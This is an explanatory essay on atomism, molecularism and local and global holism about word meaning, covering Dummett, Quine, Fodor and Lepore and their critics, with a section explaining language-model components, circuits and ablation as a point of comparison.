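# Molecularism and local holism about meaning, and what modular structure in language models shows about them

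## What are atomism, molecularism and holism about meaning?

Molecularism is the view in the philosophy of language that a word's meaning depends on a limited part of the language. It falls between atomism, on which a word's meaning depends on no other word, and global holism, on which it depends on every other word in the language. The dispute among these views took its present shape around 1950 and concerns which facts about people make their words mean what they do. Block (1998), in *Holism*, separates this question from the question of how word meanings combine in sentences, which linguists can study without much regard to the first.

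A related question arises about language models, the programs behind chatbots. They use words fluently, and researchers can examine their parts to see which ones produce that fluency.

### Inferential role

A word's inferential role is the whole pattern of inferences into and out of sentences containing it. For example, someone who accepts "Holmes killed Sikes" will go on to accept "Sikes is dead", which is an inference out of a sentence containing "kill". A speaker who learns that Holmes caused Sikes to die can conclude that Holmes killed him, which is an inference into such a sentence.

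Many philosophers identify a word's meaning with all or part of its inferential role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* collects their reasons. A thermostat responds differently to different temperatures but understands nothing, so reacting reliably to red things cannot be enough for grasping "red". One must also know that a red thing is coloured and that it is not blue. Similarly, a person who knows the expressions "table salt" and "sodium chloride" may accept that table salt dissolves but doubt that sodium chloride does. Inferential role explains this difference, but reference alone does not, because both expressions refer to the same stuff. Defenders of the approach disagree about whether the relevant inferences are those a speaker is disposed to make or those she ought to make. Some also include the steps from seeing something to saying something, and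 from saying to acting.

However we define it, an inferential role includes many inferences. From "Holmes killed Sikes" one may infer that the police will want to question Holmes, that Sikes will not eat dinner, and, with more background knowledge, much else. Few people would count the inference about dinner as part of the meaning of "kill". An inference is meaning-constitutive if it helps to fix what a word means. Other inferences merely use the word with its meaning already fixed. Philosophers who tie meaning to inference disagree about how many inferences are meaning-constitutive.

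### What "kill" depends on

An atomist holds that the meaning of "kill" doesn't depend on its relations to other expressions. Atomists usually say that a causal link between the word and actual killings fixes its meaning instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), some causal theories base a word's meaning on whatever prompted its first uses, and others on the things that speakers' concepts lead them to apply it to. Jerry Fodor, the best-known atomist, even allowed that a mind could have exactly one belief. Atomism is most plausible for words like "cat" and "red", which people can use as single words while looking at the thing in question, and is harder to defend for "unless", "of" and "quickly".

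A molecularist ties the meaning of "kill" to a limited set of other expressions, which in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example are "cause" and "die". Block has similar examples: "chase" might mean "try to catch", and "and" might get its meaning from two simple rules, one leading from "p and q" to "p", the other from "p" and "q" taken separately to "p and q". On this view, people's other beliefs about killing are not part of the word's meaning and can change without changing it. A pacifist and a general can disagree about when killing is justified and still mean the same thing by "kill". Michael Dummett defended molecularism by appealing to how people learn and understand a language, and Michael Devitt defends a version he calls semantic localism.

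Molecularism requires more than that each word depend directly on only a few others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* points out that even a restricted set of inferences for each word can link up across a whole language. Suppose that each word's meaning depends on just three others, that dependence passes along the chain, and that no chains overlap. The tenth step alone then brings in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, words, which is more than most people know. So the chains must also end somewhere or loop back into a small group of words. The meaning of "kill" may depend on that of "die", for example, but the meaning of "die" must not depend, even indirectly, on the rest of the language.

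Local holism is the view that meanings depend on one another within limited clusters, with little or no dependence between clusters. A local holist might put "kill" in a cluster with "die", "dead" and "alive", and hold that nobody could understand one of these words without the rest. Local holism is compatible with molecularism because the clusters are limited, but it adds that the dependence is mutual. A molecularist could instead say that "kill" depends on "die" but not the reverse.

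Physics supplies a better example. Block points out that nobody learns "force", "mass", "kinetic energy" and "momentum" from definitions in words they already understand, because there are no such definitions. Students learn the terms together, along with procedures for solving problems. Block presents this as a motive for holism, and it is one, but the terms that depend on each other here all belong to one theory. The example gives no reason to think that "force" also depends on an unrelated word like "squirrel". Kawczyński (2017), in *Is Meaning Holism Compatible with Semantic Minimalism?*, applies "local holism" chiefly to the words within a single sentence or utterance, and remarks that the term has no settled meaning in the literature. For a comparison with molecularism, the relevant clusters are groups of words in a vocabulary.

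For a global holist, the meanings of all expressions in a language depend on one another, so the meaning of "kill" depends on all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how this could happen with a chain of inferential connections from "squirrel" to "animal", from "animal" to "koala", and from "koala" to "Australia". Similar chains connect "squirrel" to every other word, and some connections are more direct, since anyone who knows what a squirrel is can infer that it is not a building. If all these connections help to fix meaning, changing the meaning of one word changes the meanings of the others.

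Critics attack global holism because it seems to imply that any change of belief changes every meaning. A man who stops believing that dogs make good pets would no longer mean the same by "dog" or "pet", so there would be no single claim that he used to accept and now rejects. Two people also could not disagree about dogs, because they would be talking about different things.

A meaning can depend on everything a speaker believes without changing whenever she changes her mind, so the objection that holism makes meanings unstable needs a further assumption. Suppose, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that "mug" refers to whichever set of objects makes most of a speaker's beliefs about mugs true. All of those beliefs help determine the meaning. But if she discovers that her favourite mug is in the study and not in the kitchen, neither the set of mugs nor the meaning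 changes. Evidence that many things contribute to a result therefore doesn't by itself show that the result is unstable.

### Hempel, Quine and the analytic-synthetic distinction

Holism about meaning grew out of a problem about evidence. In 1950 the philosopher of science Carl Hempel wrote that the meaning of a statement in an empirical language is reflected in all its logical relations to all the other statements of that language. He based this on how scientists test hypotheses. The hypothesis that the bacterium that causes tuberculosis is rod-shaped implies that people will see rods under a microscope only when combined with further assumptions, including a theory of how microscopes work.

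Quine (1951) generalized the point in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. When an observation conflicts with a theory, it doesn't determine which statement to give up. A scientist may drop the hypothesis, blame the instrument, claim to have hallucinated or, at the extreme, revise a law of logic. Observations therefore test statements about the world together, and Quine concluded that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science".

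This is a claim about confirmation. As Block notes, it leads to a claim about meaning only if one adds the logical positivists' doctrine that the meaning of a sentence is how one would confirm it. Most philosophers now reject that doctrine, and anyone who does can accept everything Quine wrote about evidence and remain an atomist.

Quine's picture also had more local structure than the slogan suggests. He wrote that some surprises would lead us to revise only the statement that there are brick houses on Elm Street and others on the same topic. We could revise other parts of the system instead, but we prefer to disturb it as little as possible. For him, the more likely people are in practice to revise a statement first in response to an experience, the closer the statement is to that experience. He later called the 1951 wording a "needlessly strong statement of holism". Many readers have taken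 this for a retreat, but Verhaegh argues in *Quine’s ‘Needlessly Strong’ Holism* that Quine's view never changed.

The same paper attacked the analytic-synthetic distinction, the division between sentences that are true because of what they mean and sentences that are true because of how the world is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) introduces it with pairs of sentences. "Pediatricians are doctors" seems true to anyone who knows the words, whereas "Pediatricians are rich" depends on what pediatricians earn. Likewise, if Holmes killed Sikes, it follows from the meaning of "killed" that Sikes is dead, but not that Watson is.

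The contrast is intuitive but hard to explain. Quine accepted that "No unmarried man is married" is a logical truth, since it stays true however one reinterprets "man" and "married". His doubts concerned "No bachelor is married". One can turn it into the logical truth by replacing "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man", but then one must explain what makes two expressions synonyms. Dictionaries don't explain this, because their compilers only report the synonymies they find in people's usage. Defining synonyms as expressions that can be equated in an analytic sentence is circular, since analyticity was the thing to be explained. And if people can keep any statement by making large enough changes elsewhere, and can in principle give up any statement, then no class of sentences is immune to revision in light of experience.

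Molecularists have the most to lose if the analytic-synthetic distinction fails. They need a reason to count the inference from "killed" to "dead" as part of the meaning of "killed", and the inference from "killed" to "wanted by the police" as only a belief. The distinction seems the obvious way to separate the two, and Fodor and Ernest Lepore argue that without it molecularism collapses into holism.

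### The parts of a language model

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists distributional theories among the routes to holism. These theories explain an expression's meaning by the contexts in which it appears across a large body of text. The encyclopedia associates them with large language models, which learn from such patterns. Researchers can measure how far a trained model's handling of a word spreads through the model's parts, and the spread may be less than this kind of learning might suggest.

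A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the text is "Holmes killed Sikes, so Sikes is". The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model. Each layer contains attention heads and neurons. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text, so a head at the final "is" can bring in information from "killed". Neurons work on one position at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted total of the numbers at that position and, depending on the result, adds more or less of a fixed pattern to them.

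Heads and neurons read from the list of numbers at a position and add to it without overwriting it. If *x* is the list that enters a layer, *a* is what the heads add and *m* is what the neurons add, then the list that leaves is *x* + *a* + *m*. This running sum is the main channel between parts of the network, so a neuron in a late layer can respond to something a head added in an early one. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token, and in this case "dead" should get a high probability.

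A language model uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activity. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay the same from one text to the next. Large models have billions of them, and they store what the model has learned, for example about killing or about Australia. The activity is the set of numbers that the weights produce from a particular text.

A component is any part of the network that researchers can study alone, such as an attention head or a neuron. A feature is a direction or unit in the network's activity that responds to an identifiable property of the input, such as the text being about death. Sometimes the feature is a single neuron. When the property shows only in a pattern across many of the numbers that make up the activity, the feature is a direction, which assigns a fixed weight to each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a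 high total when the property is present. A circuit is a set of connected components or features that carries out a particular behaviour, such as getting from "killed" to "dead".

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablation, which means removing it or replacing its output and seeing what changes. They may set the output to zero, or replace it with its average over many texts or with the component's output for a different sentence. If the probability of "dead" then drops sharply while the model completes sentences about koalas as before, the component mattered for predicting "dead", and this test gives no evidence that it mattered for the koala sentences.

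What a language model does with one word may depend on a small part of its machinery and knowledge, or on all of it. If it depends on all of it, every removal does some damage everywhere, and nobody can take out what the model has learned about squirrels without disturbing what it does with "Australia". An experiment that removes parts of a model traces causes inside a network, which is not what philosophers of meaning are after, so a small circuit for "kill" would not by itself make molecularism true. It would still be a case where competent use of a word depends on only a small part of the model.

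## Why did Dummett think meaning depends on limited parts of a language?

Michael Dummett (1925–2011), a British philosopher of logic and language, arrived at molecularism by asking what it takes to understand a sentence. He started from the idea that to know what a word means is to understand it, and to understand it is to be able to use it correctly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett* traces this idea to the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. On this view, questions about how meanings depend on one another are questions about speakers' abilities. For example, if the meaning of "kill" depends on the meaning of "die", nobody can understand "kill" without understanding "die".

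Dummett's fullest discussion of holism is in chapter 10 of *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics* (1991), based on lectures he gave at Harvard in 1976. By then he called the theories he favoured "compositional" rather than "molecular", his earlier term. In *Is the "Bottom-Up" Approach from the Theory of Meaning to Metaphysics Possible?*, Gaifman (1996) thinks the old word no longer fits because Dummett had come to let some words depend on one another. Dummett's view is still molecularist in the broad sense, since the groups of interdependent words are meant to be small.

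### Dominoes and code words

Holists and their opponents agree that a sentence's meaning depends on its words and their order. They disagree about what else a person must know to understand it. Dummett explains that, for holists, this extra knowledge is the same for every sentence, namely the entire language. This conflicts with common sense, but he uses an analogy to show that it isn't absurd. To know what a domino can do in a game, a player must see how many dots are on each half, which varies between dominoes, and must also know the rules, which are the same for every domino.

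By contrast, in the substitution code of one Sherlock Holmes story, a different drawing of a dancing man stands for each letter. Holmes can decipher a word letter by letter, and he needs to know only the symbols in it. Dummett thinks sentences are more like these code words than like dominoes.

Dummett accepts Wittgenstein's remark that to understand a sentence is to understand a language, so he doesn't think anyone could understand just one sentence. He thinks the philosopher Gareth Evans's "generality constraint" makes the point more explicit. In his example, someone who understands "That cow is lying down" must also understand sentences such as "This cow is standing up" and "That horse is lying down". But the language can be a fragment of German, say, that might have been somebody's whole language, even though its speakers couldn't express much of what Germans say.

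Gaifman objects that dominoes are too simple and uniform to represent holism fairly, and proposes chess instead. Suppose that players could castle with a rook that had already moved and come back. The rook's role would change somewhat, but it is not clear that the queen's would. Under another rule, the game is a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and changing fifty to sixty would change almost nothing. A holist can therefore hold that all the rules form one system while denying that each rule matters much to every piece. Dummett's choice between dominoes and codes omits this milder holism.

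### Two kinds of sentence containing "fragile"

A person can understand a word without understanding every sentence that contains it. Dummett concludes that a theory of meaning must divide these sentences into two kinds. Understanding "fragile" consists in being able to understand a representative sample of the simple sentences containing it, such as "That plate is fragile". To understand a sentence of the second kind, such as "I'm afraid that I forgot that it was fragile", a person must already understand "fragile", but she could understand the word without understanding that sentence.

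A similar division applies to the ways of verifying a sentence. The direct way to verify "There are thirty desks in the classroom" is to count the desks. If they stand in five rows of six, multiplying is quicker, but on Dummett's view the meaning of the sentence lies in the counting. A molecularist can therefore accept that any number of arguments, some very roundabout, can lead to a sentence, while holding that only a few simple ones constitute its meaning.

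Dummett says that one expression depends on another when understanding the first requires understanding the second. For example, to understand what it means to call a person vindictive, one must first know what a vindictive act is. He requires dependence to run almost entirely one way, so that the expressions of a language come close to forming a partial ordering. If *x* < *y* means that understanding *y* requires first understanding *x*, the relation is a strict partial ordering when no expression comes before itself and *x* < *z* whenever *x* < *y* and *y* < *z*. Some pairs can be unranked, as "fragile" and "vindictive" presumably are.

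The ordering is only approximate because Dummett allows clusters of words that people can understand only together. His examples are the general colour words ("red", "green", "blue", "brown"), the pair "male" and "female", and the trio "father of", "mother of" and "child of". Words in a cluster depend on one another, but outside the cluster they can depend only on words lower in the ordering.

If expressions that depend on one another are grouped into clusters, the clusters will always form a partial ordering, provided that whenever A depends on B and B depends on C, A also depends on C. Even a language in which every word depended on every other would satisfy the requirement, because all its words would form a single cluster. The ordering therefore conflicts with holism only if something keeps the clusters small.

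### What keeps the clusters small?

Dummett asks what could stop a holist from declaring the whole vocabulary one cluster. He answers that the words in a cluster must always be able to replace one another without making a sentence meaningless, though the replacement may change what the sentence means. Replacing "red" with "green" in "The door is red" changes the sentence's meaning, but replacing it with "unless" makes the sentence meaningless. "Red" and "unless" therefore can't share a cluster, so the whole English vocabulary can't be one cluster.

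This stops the holist from making the declaration, but it gives her no reason to abandon holism. The test concerns which words fit into the same places in sentences, while dependence concerns what a person must understand to understand something else. A holist who believes that "red" and "unless" depend on each other can agree that they aren't interchangeable. She will conclude that mutual dependence crosses the boundaries of Dummett's clusters, and that the kind of ordering he wants doesn't exist.

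The test also seems to exclude groups that Dummett needs. As Gaifman reconstructs his view, a speaker who understands "red" must understand some sentences like "this is red", and a speaker who understands "this is" must understand some sentences like "this is red" or "this is big". The two expressions get their meanings together, from a shared fragment of language, but "red" can't replace "this is" in a sentence. "Kill" and "dead" also fail the test, even if they depend on each other as a local holist might think, because "Holmes dead Sikes" isn't a sentence. Dummett would have to find a one-way order in such cases or relax the test, and relaxing it would reopen the question of how large a cluster can grow. His reasons for expecting small clusters have to come from outside the test, chiefly from what speakers can show and what learners can master.

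### Understanding must show in use

Slade (1982), in *Anti-Realism*, gives the name "manifestation argument" to Dummett's demand that speakers be able to show their understanding in what they say and do. Dummett uses it mainly against realists, who hold that a sentence can be true even if nobody could ever find out. With a further premise about the size of the abilities involved, it becomes an argument for molecularism:

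1. To understand a sentence is to be able to use it correctly.
2. We may credit a speaker with that understanding only if we can say how she could show it in her use of language.
3. Speakers understand particular sentences, so we must be able to say what shows that a speaker understands this sentence, and not merely that she speaks the language.
4. The ability that shows this is a limited one, which she could have without mastering the rest of the language.
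5. The meaning of a sentence therefore depends on only a limited part of the language.

Understanding may not be an ability at all. Gaifman considers a realist who treats correct use as evidence of understanding, not as understanding itself, much as physicists treat observations as evidence of an unobservable particle. Dummett replied that speakers consciously understand what they say and don't merely react as they have been trained to, like people obeying a post-hypnotic suggestion. He thought a theory of meaning should explain what this understanding is. Gaifman answers that we can explain it by relating it to other concepts, without reducing it to behaviour. A molecularist may not need to win this dispute, since it might be enough that understanding normally affects what people do.

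The demand that speakers be able to show their understanding is also looser than it first appears. Gaifman points out that checking some claims that a number is prime would take more symbols than there are elementary particles. Dummett would still count the truth of such a claim as something we can recognise "in principle". Gaifman uses the example to criticise the case against realism, but it also bears on molecularism. If an ability can include calculations that nobody could ever finish, it isn't obvious why the ability needed to understand one sentence has to be small.

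Dummett has a good reason for looking at particular sentences. People often fail to understand a sentence because they don't know one word in it. He thought that holists could not explain this, but Gaifman shows how they could. A mechanic finds a defective part by trying it in other machines, and a holist can likewise test words in other sentences. Suppose that John doesn't understand "Alice thought that her uncle was a bachelor". He knows that a mother's brother is an uncle, and he understands other sentences about what people thought, but he sees no connection between "bachelor" and "unmarried", so the problem must be with "bachelor". We find this out by watching John use many other sentences, as a holist would expect.

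The argument depends mostly on the claim that the ability is limited. Weiss (2002), in *Knowledge of the meaning-theory*, presents the dispute between molecularists and holists as a question about whether to ascribe knowledge of a language all at once or in "small chunks". The demand for public evidence doesn't settle this question, because a holist can claim to meet it too. A domino player shows that she knows the rules of the whole game by playing particular dominoes at the right moments. A holist can say that a speaker likewise shows knowledge of a whole language by using one sentence correctly. Slade accepts the manifestation argument but exempts holistic theories from its case against realism. Slade also separates two ideas that Dummett combines under molecularity. The first is that speakers can publicly show what they mean, and the second is that we can state a sentence's meaning using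 sentences no more complex than it is. A theory might satisfy the first without the second.

### A language must be learnable in stages

Learning seems to offer more direct evidence that the abilities are limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the objection in Dummett's *Frege: Philosophy of Language* (1973) and again in his work of 1976 and 1991. Spelled out, it runs:

1. People learn a language in stages.
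2. At each stage a learner understands some sentences of the language and not others.
3. If global holism is true, nobody can understand any sentence of a language without knowing the whole of it.
4. A learner would then understand nothing until she had learned everything, and there could be no intermediate stages.
5. Since there are such stages, global holism is false, and people can master parts of a language before the whole.

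People clearly learn languages gradually, but it is less clear that a learner either understands a sentence or doesn't. A child who uses "dog" for dogs and occasionally for a sheep partly understands the word. A holist can say that only full understanding requires the whole language. On that view, a learner need not complete one stage before starting the next.

This reply implies that adults also understand their language only in part, because none of them knows all of it. Gaifman accepts this. He thinks of a language as a community's network, which no single speaker masters. Understanding a word means having an adequate piece of the network around it, and how much is adequate varies with people's purposes. He compares this with driving. A complete theory of driving would give the best response to every road and speed. Nobody could meet that standard, but we still tell good drivers from bad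 ones and issue licences.

A holist can also accept that understanding is all or nothing but deny that the child is learning part of a fixed language. On this view, she has complete command of a small personal language at each stage, and a larger one then replaces it. Dummett's remark that a fragment of German could be somebody's whole language makes this easy to imagine. But the reply brings back the objection that holism makes meanings unstable, because a child who says "The dog is asleep" would mean something different from her mother, and something different again next month. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reply explains learning but makes communication mysterious. A holist who gives it must add that people can communicate when their meanings are merely similar.

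Jönsson (2014), in *Semantic Holism and Language Learning*, goes further and argues that Dummett had the relation between holism and learning backwards. Using a simple formal system, Jönsson separates the troublesome kind of holism into three components and shows that the problem arises only when all three are present. Even Dummett's strong version of holism is compatible with one natural understanding of learning step by step. Jönsson then argues that every form of holism helps learners. Holism might help a child learn colour words, for instance, because if the words exclude one another, learning where "red" stops also teaches the child something about where "orange" begins. Results about a formal system don't tell us how children learn, but Dummett's objection was that holism makes gradual learning impossible, so showing one coherent way that gradual learning could happen under holism is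 enough to answer him.

Molecularists also have a problem explaining learning. If understanding "fragile" consists in understanding sentences like "That plate is fragile", a learner has to grasp the sentences first. Pinto (2001), in *The Justification of Deduction*, asks how she then comes to understand the word. If she grasps each sentence as an unanalysed whole, she can't learn from them what "fragile" contributes, however many she grasps.

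Tennant (1987), in *Holism, molecularity and truth*, looks for a middle position on which language is very complex, as the holist says, but has enough manageable structure for a theory of meaning to work. Pinto uses a passage from Tennant to explain how learners find such structure. They work out from context roughly what some whole sentences mean and guess how the sentences divide into parts. These guesses let them assign meanings to the words that the sentences share, and they then use the words to understand sentences they have never heard. Pinto adds that a moderate holist will deny that this process is ever complete, since some new sentences will always force learners to revise what they took the words to mean. Dummett's argument doesn't settle whether this happens often enough to matter, which is partly a question about actual languages.

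Even if the learnability argument refutes global holism, it doesn't establish molecularism, because an atomist can also explain how people learn words a few at a time. What people or language models learn first is also an uncertain guide to which meanings depend on which others. For example, a beginner at chess can learn how the rook moves before she hears of castling, although castling is part of what a rook can do.

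### Can a holist criticise a law of logic?

Dummett also resisted holism because it seems to put the laws of logic beyond criticism. A molecularist can test the law that, for any statement P, either P or not P, by first working out what "or" and "not" mean from simple sentences and then asking whether the law follows. A holist thinks that all the arguments speakers accept, however indirect, help to fix the meaning of every sentence, so no meanings are settled beforehand against which to check the law. On this view, people who adopt a different logic change the meanings of their words, which they are entitled to do.

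Dummett wanted to allow for criticism of a practice because of mathematicians like L. E. J. Brouwer, the founder of intuitionism, who rejected the law of excluded middle for infinite collections. Brouwer made his name by proving theorems in classical topology, so he knew how to do classical mathematics, but he also held that it was meaningless. Dummett thought this position made sense because people can follow the rules of a practice expertly and still be right that the rules don't fit together.

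Gaifman replies that people criticise and revise established practices all the time without first securing a foundation. They suspend some of the connections between their concepts while relying on others, and then connect the concepts in a new way. If that is right, a holist can criticise a law of logic, though not by testing it against meanings that existed before it. Dummett's argument also has little force for anyone who doubts that a theory of meaning should be able to overturn classical logic. Gaifman suspects that Dummett insisted on an ordering of meanings partly because he needed one to settle disputes in metaphysics.

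### Can anyone work out the ordering?

To apply Dummett's view to a real vocabulary, we would have to say which expressions depend on which. Gaifman thinks the attempt soon breaks down. If understanding "human" requires knowing that humans are animals, then "human" depends on "animal". Understanding "red" and "blue" seems to involve knowing that they are colours, as opposed to sounds or tastes, so perhaps they depend on "colour", and "colour" on "sound". Does "animal" depend on "life", or "life" on "animal", or both? "Push them a bit and such questions cease to have answers", Gaifman writes. Looking at what individual speakers know doesn't help, since a beginner in English may be able to translate "male" into her own language but not "female". The dependence Dummett has in mind must hold between the concepts.

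Dummett has an answer of sorts in his discussion of the word "distance". A person who fully understands it knows how to measure distances and what the measurements are for, such as working out how long a journey will take. That knowledge draws on facts about rigid objects and how fast animals move, and those facts lead to others, until understanding "distance" seems to require the whole language. Dummett says that a theory need not include everything we would intuitively require for full understanding in the word's meaning. A theorist divides the knowledge among the words of the language in whatever way gives a workable account of the whole.

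On this answer, we would need the best theory of meaning, not our intuitions about "human" and "animal", to decide whether one depends on the other. Nobody has produced that theory. Dummett concedes that only a convincing non-holistic theory of meaning would definitively refute global holism, but he points out that holists haven't given even a sketch of their own theory.

Gaifman also objects to Dummett's claim that understanding a sentence never requires understanding sentences of greater logical complexity. The word "force" gets its meaning partly from physical laws, and stating those laws takes much more complex sentences than "A force is acting on the ball". Dummett accepts holism for scientific theories of this kind but denies that it spreads to ordinary speech. When physicians gave up the theory that four humours govern the body, everyday language lost little, and kept a few adjectives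 such as "phlegmatic". Gaifman replies that ordinary words like "war", "insurance company" and "point of view" behave in the same way as "force". It is hard to imagine anyone learning "insurance company" from simple sentences without also learning about premiums, losses and what happens if a house burns down.

Gaifman still thinks that Dummett is right about some cases. To understand "Jane hopes that the bridge will withstand the earthquake", one must understand "The bridge will withstand the earthquake", but not the other way round. Reports of what people hope, think or forget depend in this way on sentences that don't mention anyone's state of mind. It seems that a language for talking only about stars, frogs and pebbles could exist on its own. It would be small, though, because many of the things we talk about are defined partly by human purposes. Of the things Lewis Carroll's walrus wanted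 to talk about (shoes, ships, sealing wax, cabbages and kings), Gaifman counts only cabbages as involving no human purposes by definition.

His other case comes from mathematics. Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. A high-school student can understand this exactly as Fermat did. Andrew Wiles's proof uses ideas that nobody in Fermat's time could have imagined, but it proves the same claim. The whole numbers form a cluster in the local holist's sense, since one has to grasp their order and the step from each number to the next together. Understanding the real numbers, which include fractions and numbers like √2, requires understanding the whole numbers, but not vice versa. Gaifman concludes that holists must add one-way dependencies like this to their account, because a network of implications doesn't show the direction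 of these dependencies or provide a useful measure of their strength.

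## If some inferences fix meaning, must all of them?

Dummett gave examples of limited dependence but no general way to tell where it stops. In *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore set out an argument that the dependence has no limit. If some of the inferences involving a word help to fix its meaning, there seems to be no reason to exclude the others, and molecularism turns into holism.

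### The argument for collapse

Fodor and Lepore call a property "anatomic" if nothing could have it alone. Lepore (1996), in *Reflexions sur l'holisme*, gives the example of being a sibling. A world could contain just one rock but not just one sibling, though two would be enough. A property is holistic if, whenever one thing has it, many others must have it too. Pataut (2008), in *Holisme, anatomicité et hiérarchie*, explains that being a natural number is holistic because every natural number has a successor that is also a natural number.

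Applied to meaning, the argument runs:

1. Having a meaning is an anatomic property, so no expression could have a meaning if no other expression did.
2. If meaning is anatomic, some of an expression's inferences help to fix what it means.
3. No principled line separates those inferences from the rest, because Quine undermined the analytic-synthetic distinction.
4. Therefore all of an expression's inferences help to fix its meaning.

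Since a word's inferences lead, directly or through other words, to the whole language, the conclusion amounts to global holism.

The second step doesn't follow by logic alone. Lepore admits that something other than inference might explain why meanings can't occur on their own, but he thinks inferential role is the only plausible explanation. "Blue", for example, may mean what it does partly because people infer "This is not red" from "This is blue".

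Fodor and Lepore thought this the best argument available for holism, though Lepore recalls that they had trouble finding a holist who had stated it. They rejected its conclusion because holism seemed to make communication inexplicable and to rule out psychological laws that cover more than one person. If the conclusion is false and the third step is true, the mistake must be the earlier claim that meaning is anatomic. Molecularists and holists both accept that claim, so only atomism is left. Much of the book therefore criticises the theories of meaning that seem to support the first step.

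Fodor and Lepore had already reached a similar choice with a different argument in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* (1991). The meaning of "brown cow" comes from the meanings of "brown" and "cow" and the way they are combined. Inferential roles don't seem to combine like this. Someone who believes that brown cows are dangerous will infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", but not from "brown" or from "cow". So a word's meaning can't be its whole inferential role. It could be the word's role in analytic inferences, such as the one from "cow" to "animal", but only if there are such inferences. If the analytic-synthetic distinction is sound, the third step fails. If it isn't, inferences don't fix the meanings of words at all, and Fodor and Lepore see little alternative to atomism.

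According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block defended holism against this objection by replying that inferential roles do combine if we count enough inferences. If "dangerous if it's brown" is part of the role of "cow", then "dangerous" follows from "brown cow". Excluding that inference from the role of "cow" would assume that some inferences don't count, which is what holists deny.

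Atomism also has problems, and Lepore was less attached to it than Fodor was. Lepore finds it hard to believe that anyone could have the concept of DNA without any other concept from biology. He also mentions Quine's point that wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached rabbit parts, so a causal link between rabbits and "rabbit" doesn't determine which of the two the word means. Fodor later tried to solve this problem by appealing to the inferences people make with the word. Lepore couldn't easily see how Fodor could do this without giving up the third step.

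### Some other expressions, or these ones in particular?

The claim that meaning is anatomic has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, an expression can have meaning only if some other expressions do, no matter which ones. On the strong reading, particular other expressions must have meaning too, as "kill" might need "die".

Suppose that a language has only two sentences, "It is raining" and "It is windy", and that neither could have a meaning if the other didn't. If we then add "Squirrels eat acorns", the sentence about rain doesn't depend on the new one, on the weak reading, because it could already have a meaning without it. It also no longer depends on the sentence about wind, because if that sentence disappeared, the one about squirrels could take its place. We could add a million more sentences without making "It is raining" depend on any particular one of them, let alone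 all of them.

Even if a word needed a great many others before it could mean anything, that wouldn't establish holism, which is a claim about how the meanings of expressions depend on one another. As Ludwig (1993) points out in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, the requirement would only concern how many meaningful expressions there must be.

Even the weak reading needs some restriction on what counts as a language. Ludwig notes that if a language is any pairing of expressions with meanings, then the word "dog" paired with its usual meaning is a complete language, and meaning isn't anatomic at all. Counting only languages that a speaker could understand avoids this, but then one has to show that nobody could understand just one word.

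Lepore later acknowledged that the argument needs the strong reading, which goes beyond the book's official definition. He restated the argument in terms of beliefs: for every proposition, there is some particular other proposition that a person must believe in order to believe the first. If there is no principled difference between the propositions she must believe and those she needn't, then anyone who believes one proposition believes all of them. The weak reading gives no list of required beliefs, so the argument can't go on to claim that the list lacks a principled boundary.

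Molecularists generally accept the strong reading. They think "kill" needs "die", or something close to it, and not just any other word. Distinguishing the two readings therefore doesn't answer the argument against them, but it shows that whether the argument succeeds depends on the third step.

### Can there be a line that nobody can draw?

No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are bald and others aren't. Block calls the collapse argument fallacious for this reason. A line can also be unknown without being vague. Before anyone had heard of atomic numbers, nobody could say what separated gold from everything that looked like it, but something did. Yen (2017), in *Non-holistic Meaning Anatomism and the No-Principled-Basis Consideration*, finds the same kind of reply in John Perry's work of 1994 and in later work by Paul Boghossian, Devitt and Block. That nobody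 has an accepted test for meaning-constitutive inferences doesn't show that there aren't any, or that all inferences are meaning-constitutive. (Researchers face a similar difficulty when they choose how large an effect a component must have to belong to a circuit.)

Fodor and Lepore had conceded that the argument resembles a slippery slope, a form notorious for leading from true premises to false conclusions. Lepore later had second thoughts about the comparison. The classic slippery slope removes one grain at a time from a heap of sand, whereas the collapse argument doesn't repeat any step. He suggested that it has this form instead:

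- Some Fs are G.
- There is no principled difference between the Fs that are G and the Fs that aren't.
- So all Fs are G.

Here the Fs are a word's inferences, and an F is G if it helps fix the word's meaning. The argument is valid if the second line means that either all Fs are G or none are. But molecularists deny this, and the difficulty of defining "analytic" gives them little reason to change their minds. If the line means only that nobody can state a rule for telling the Fs that are G from those that aren't, Quine's arguments may support it, but the conclusion no longer follows.

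Fodor and Lepore take Quine to have shown that the analytic/synthetic distinction is "unprincipled", by which they mean that no sentence is true or false solely because of what it means, not that the distinction is vague. Boghossian (1993), in *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?*, answers that nobody who believes in facts about meaning can accept this. That includes atomists, who need such facts as much as molecularists do. If there are facts about what words mean, there are facts about which words mean the same. "Vixen" and "female fox" presumably do, and then "This is a female fox" follows from "This is a vixen" by meaning and logic alone.

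Fodor and Lepore's own book contains an example that helps Boghossian. On B. F. Skinner's behaviourist theory, "dog" means dog because people habitually say it when dogs are around. A speaker who had the same habit with "shmog" would have two words with one meaning, and "Whatever is a dog is a shmog" would be analytic for her. It would be odd if Quine's arguments could refute Skinner's theory without any evidence about speakers, and Fodor and Lepore agree that they can't.

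Block adds that the argument also threatens holism. If only analytic inferences can fix meaning and no inferences are analytic, it follows that none fix meaning, not that all do. On this reading, the third step contradicts the second.

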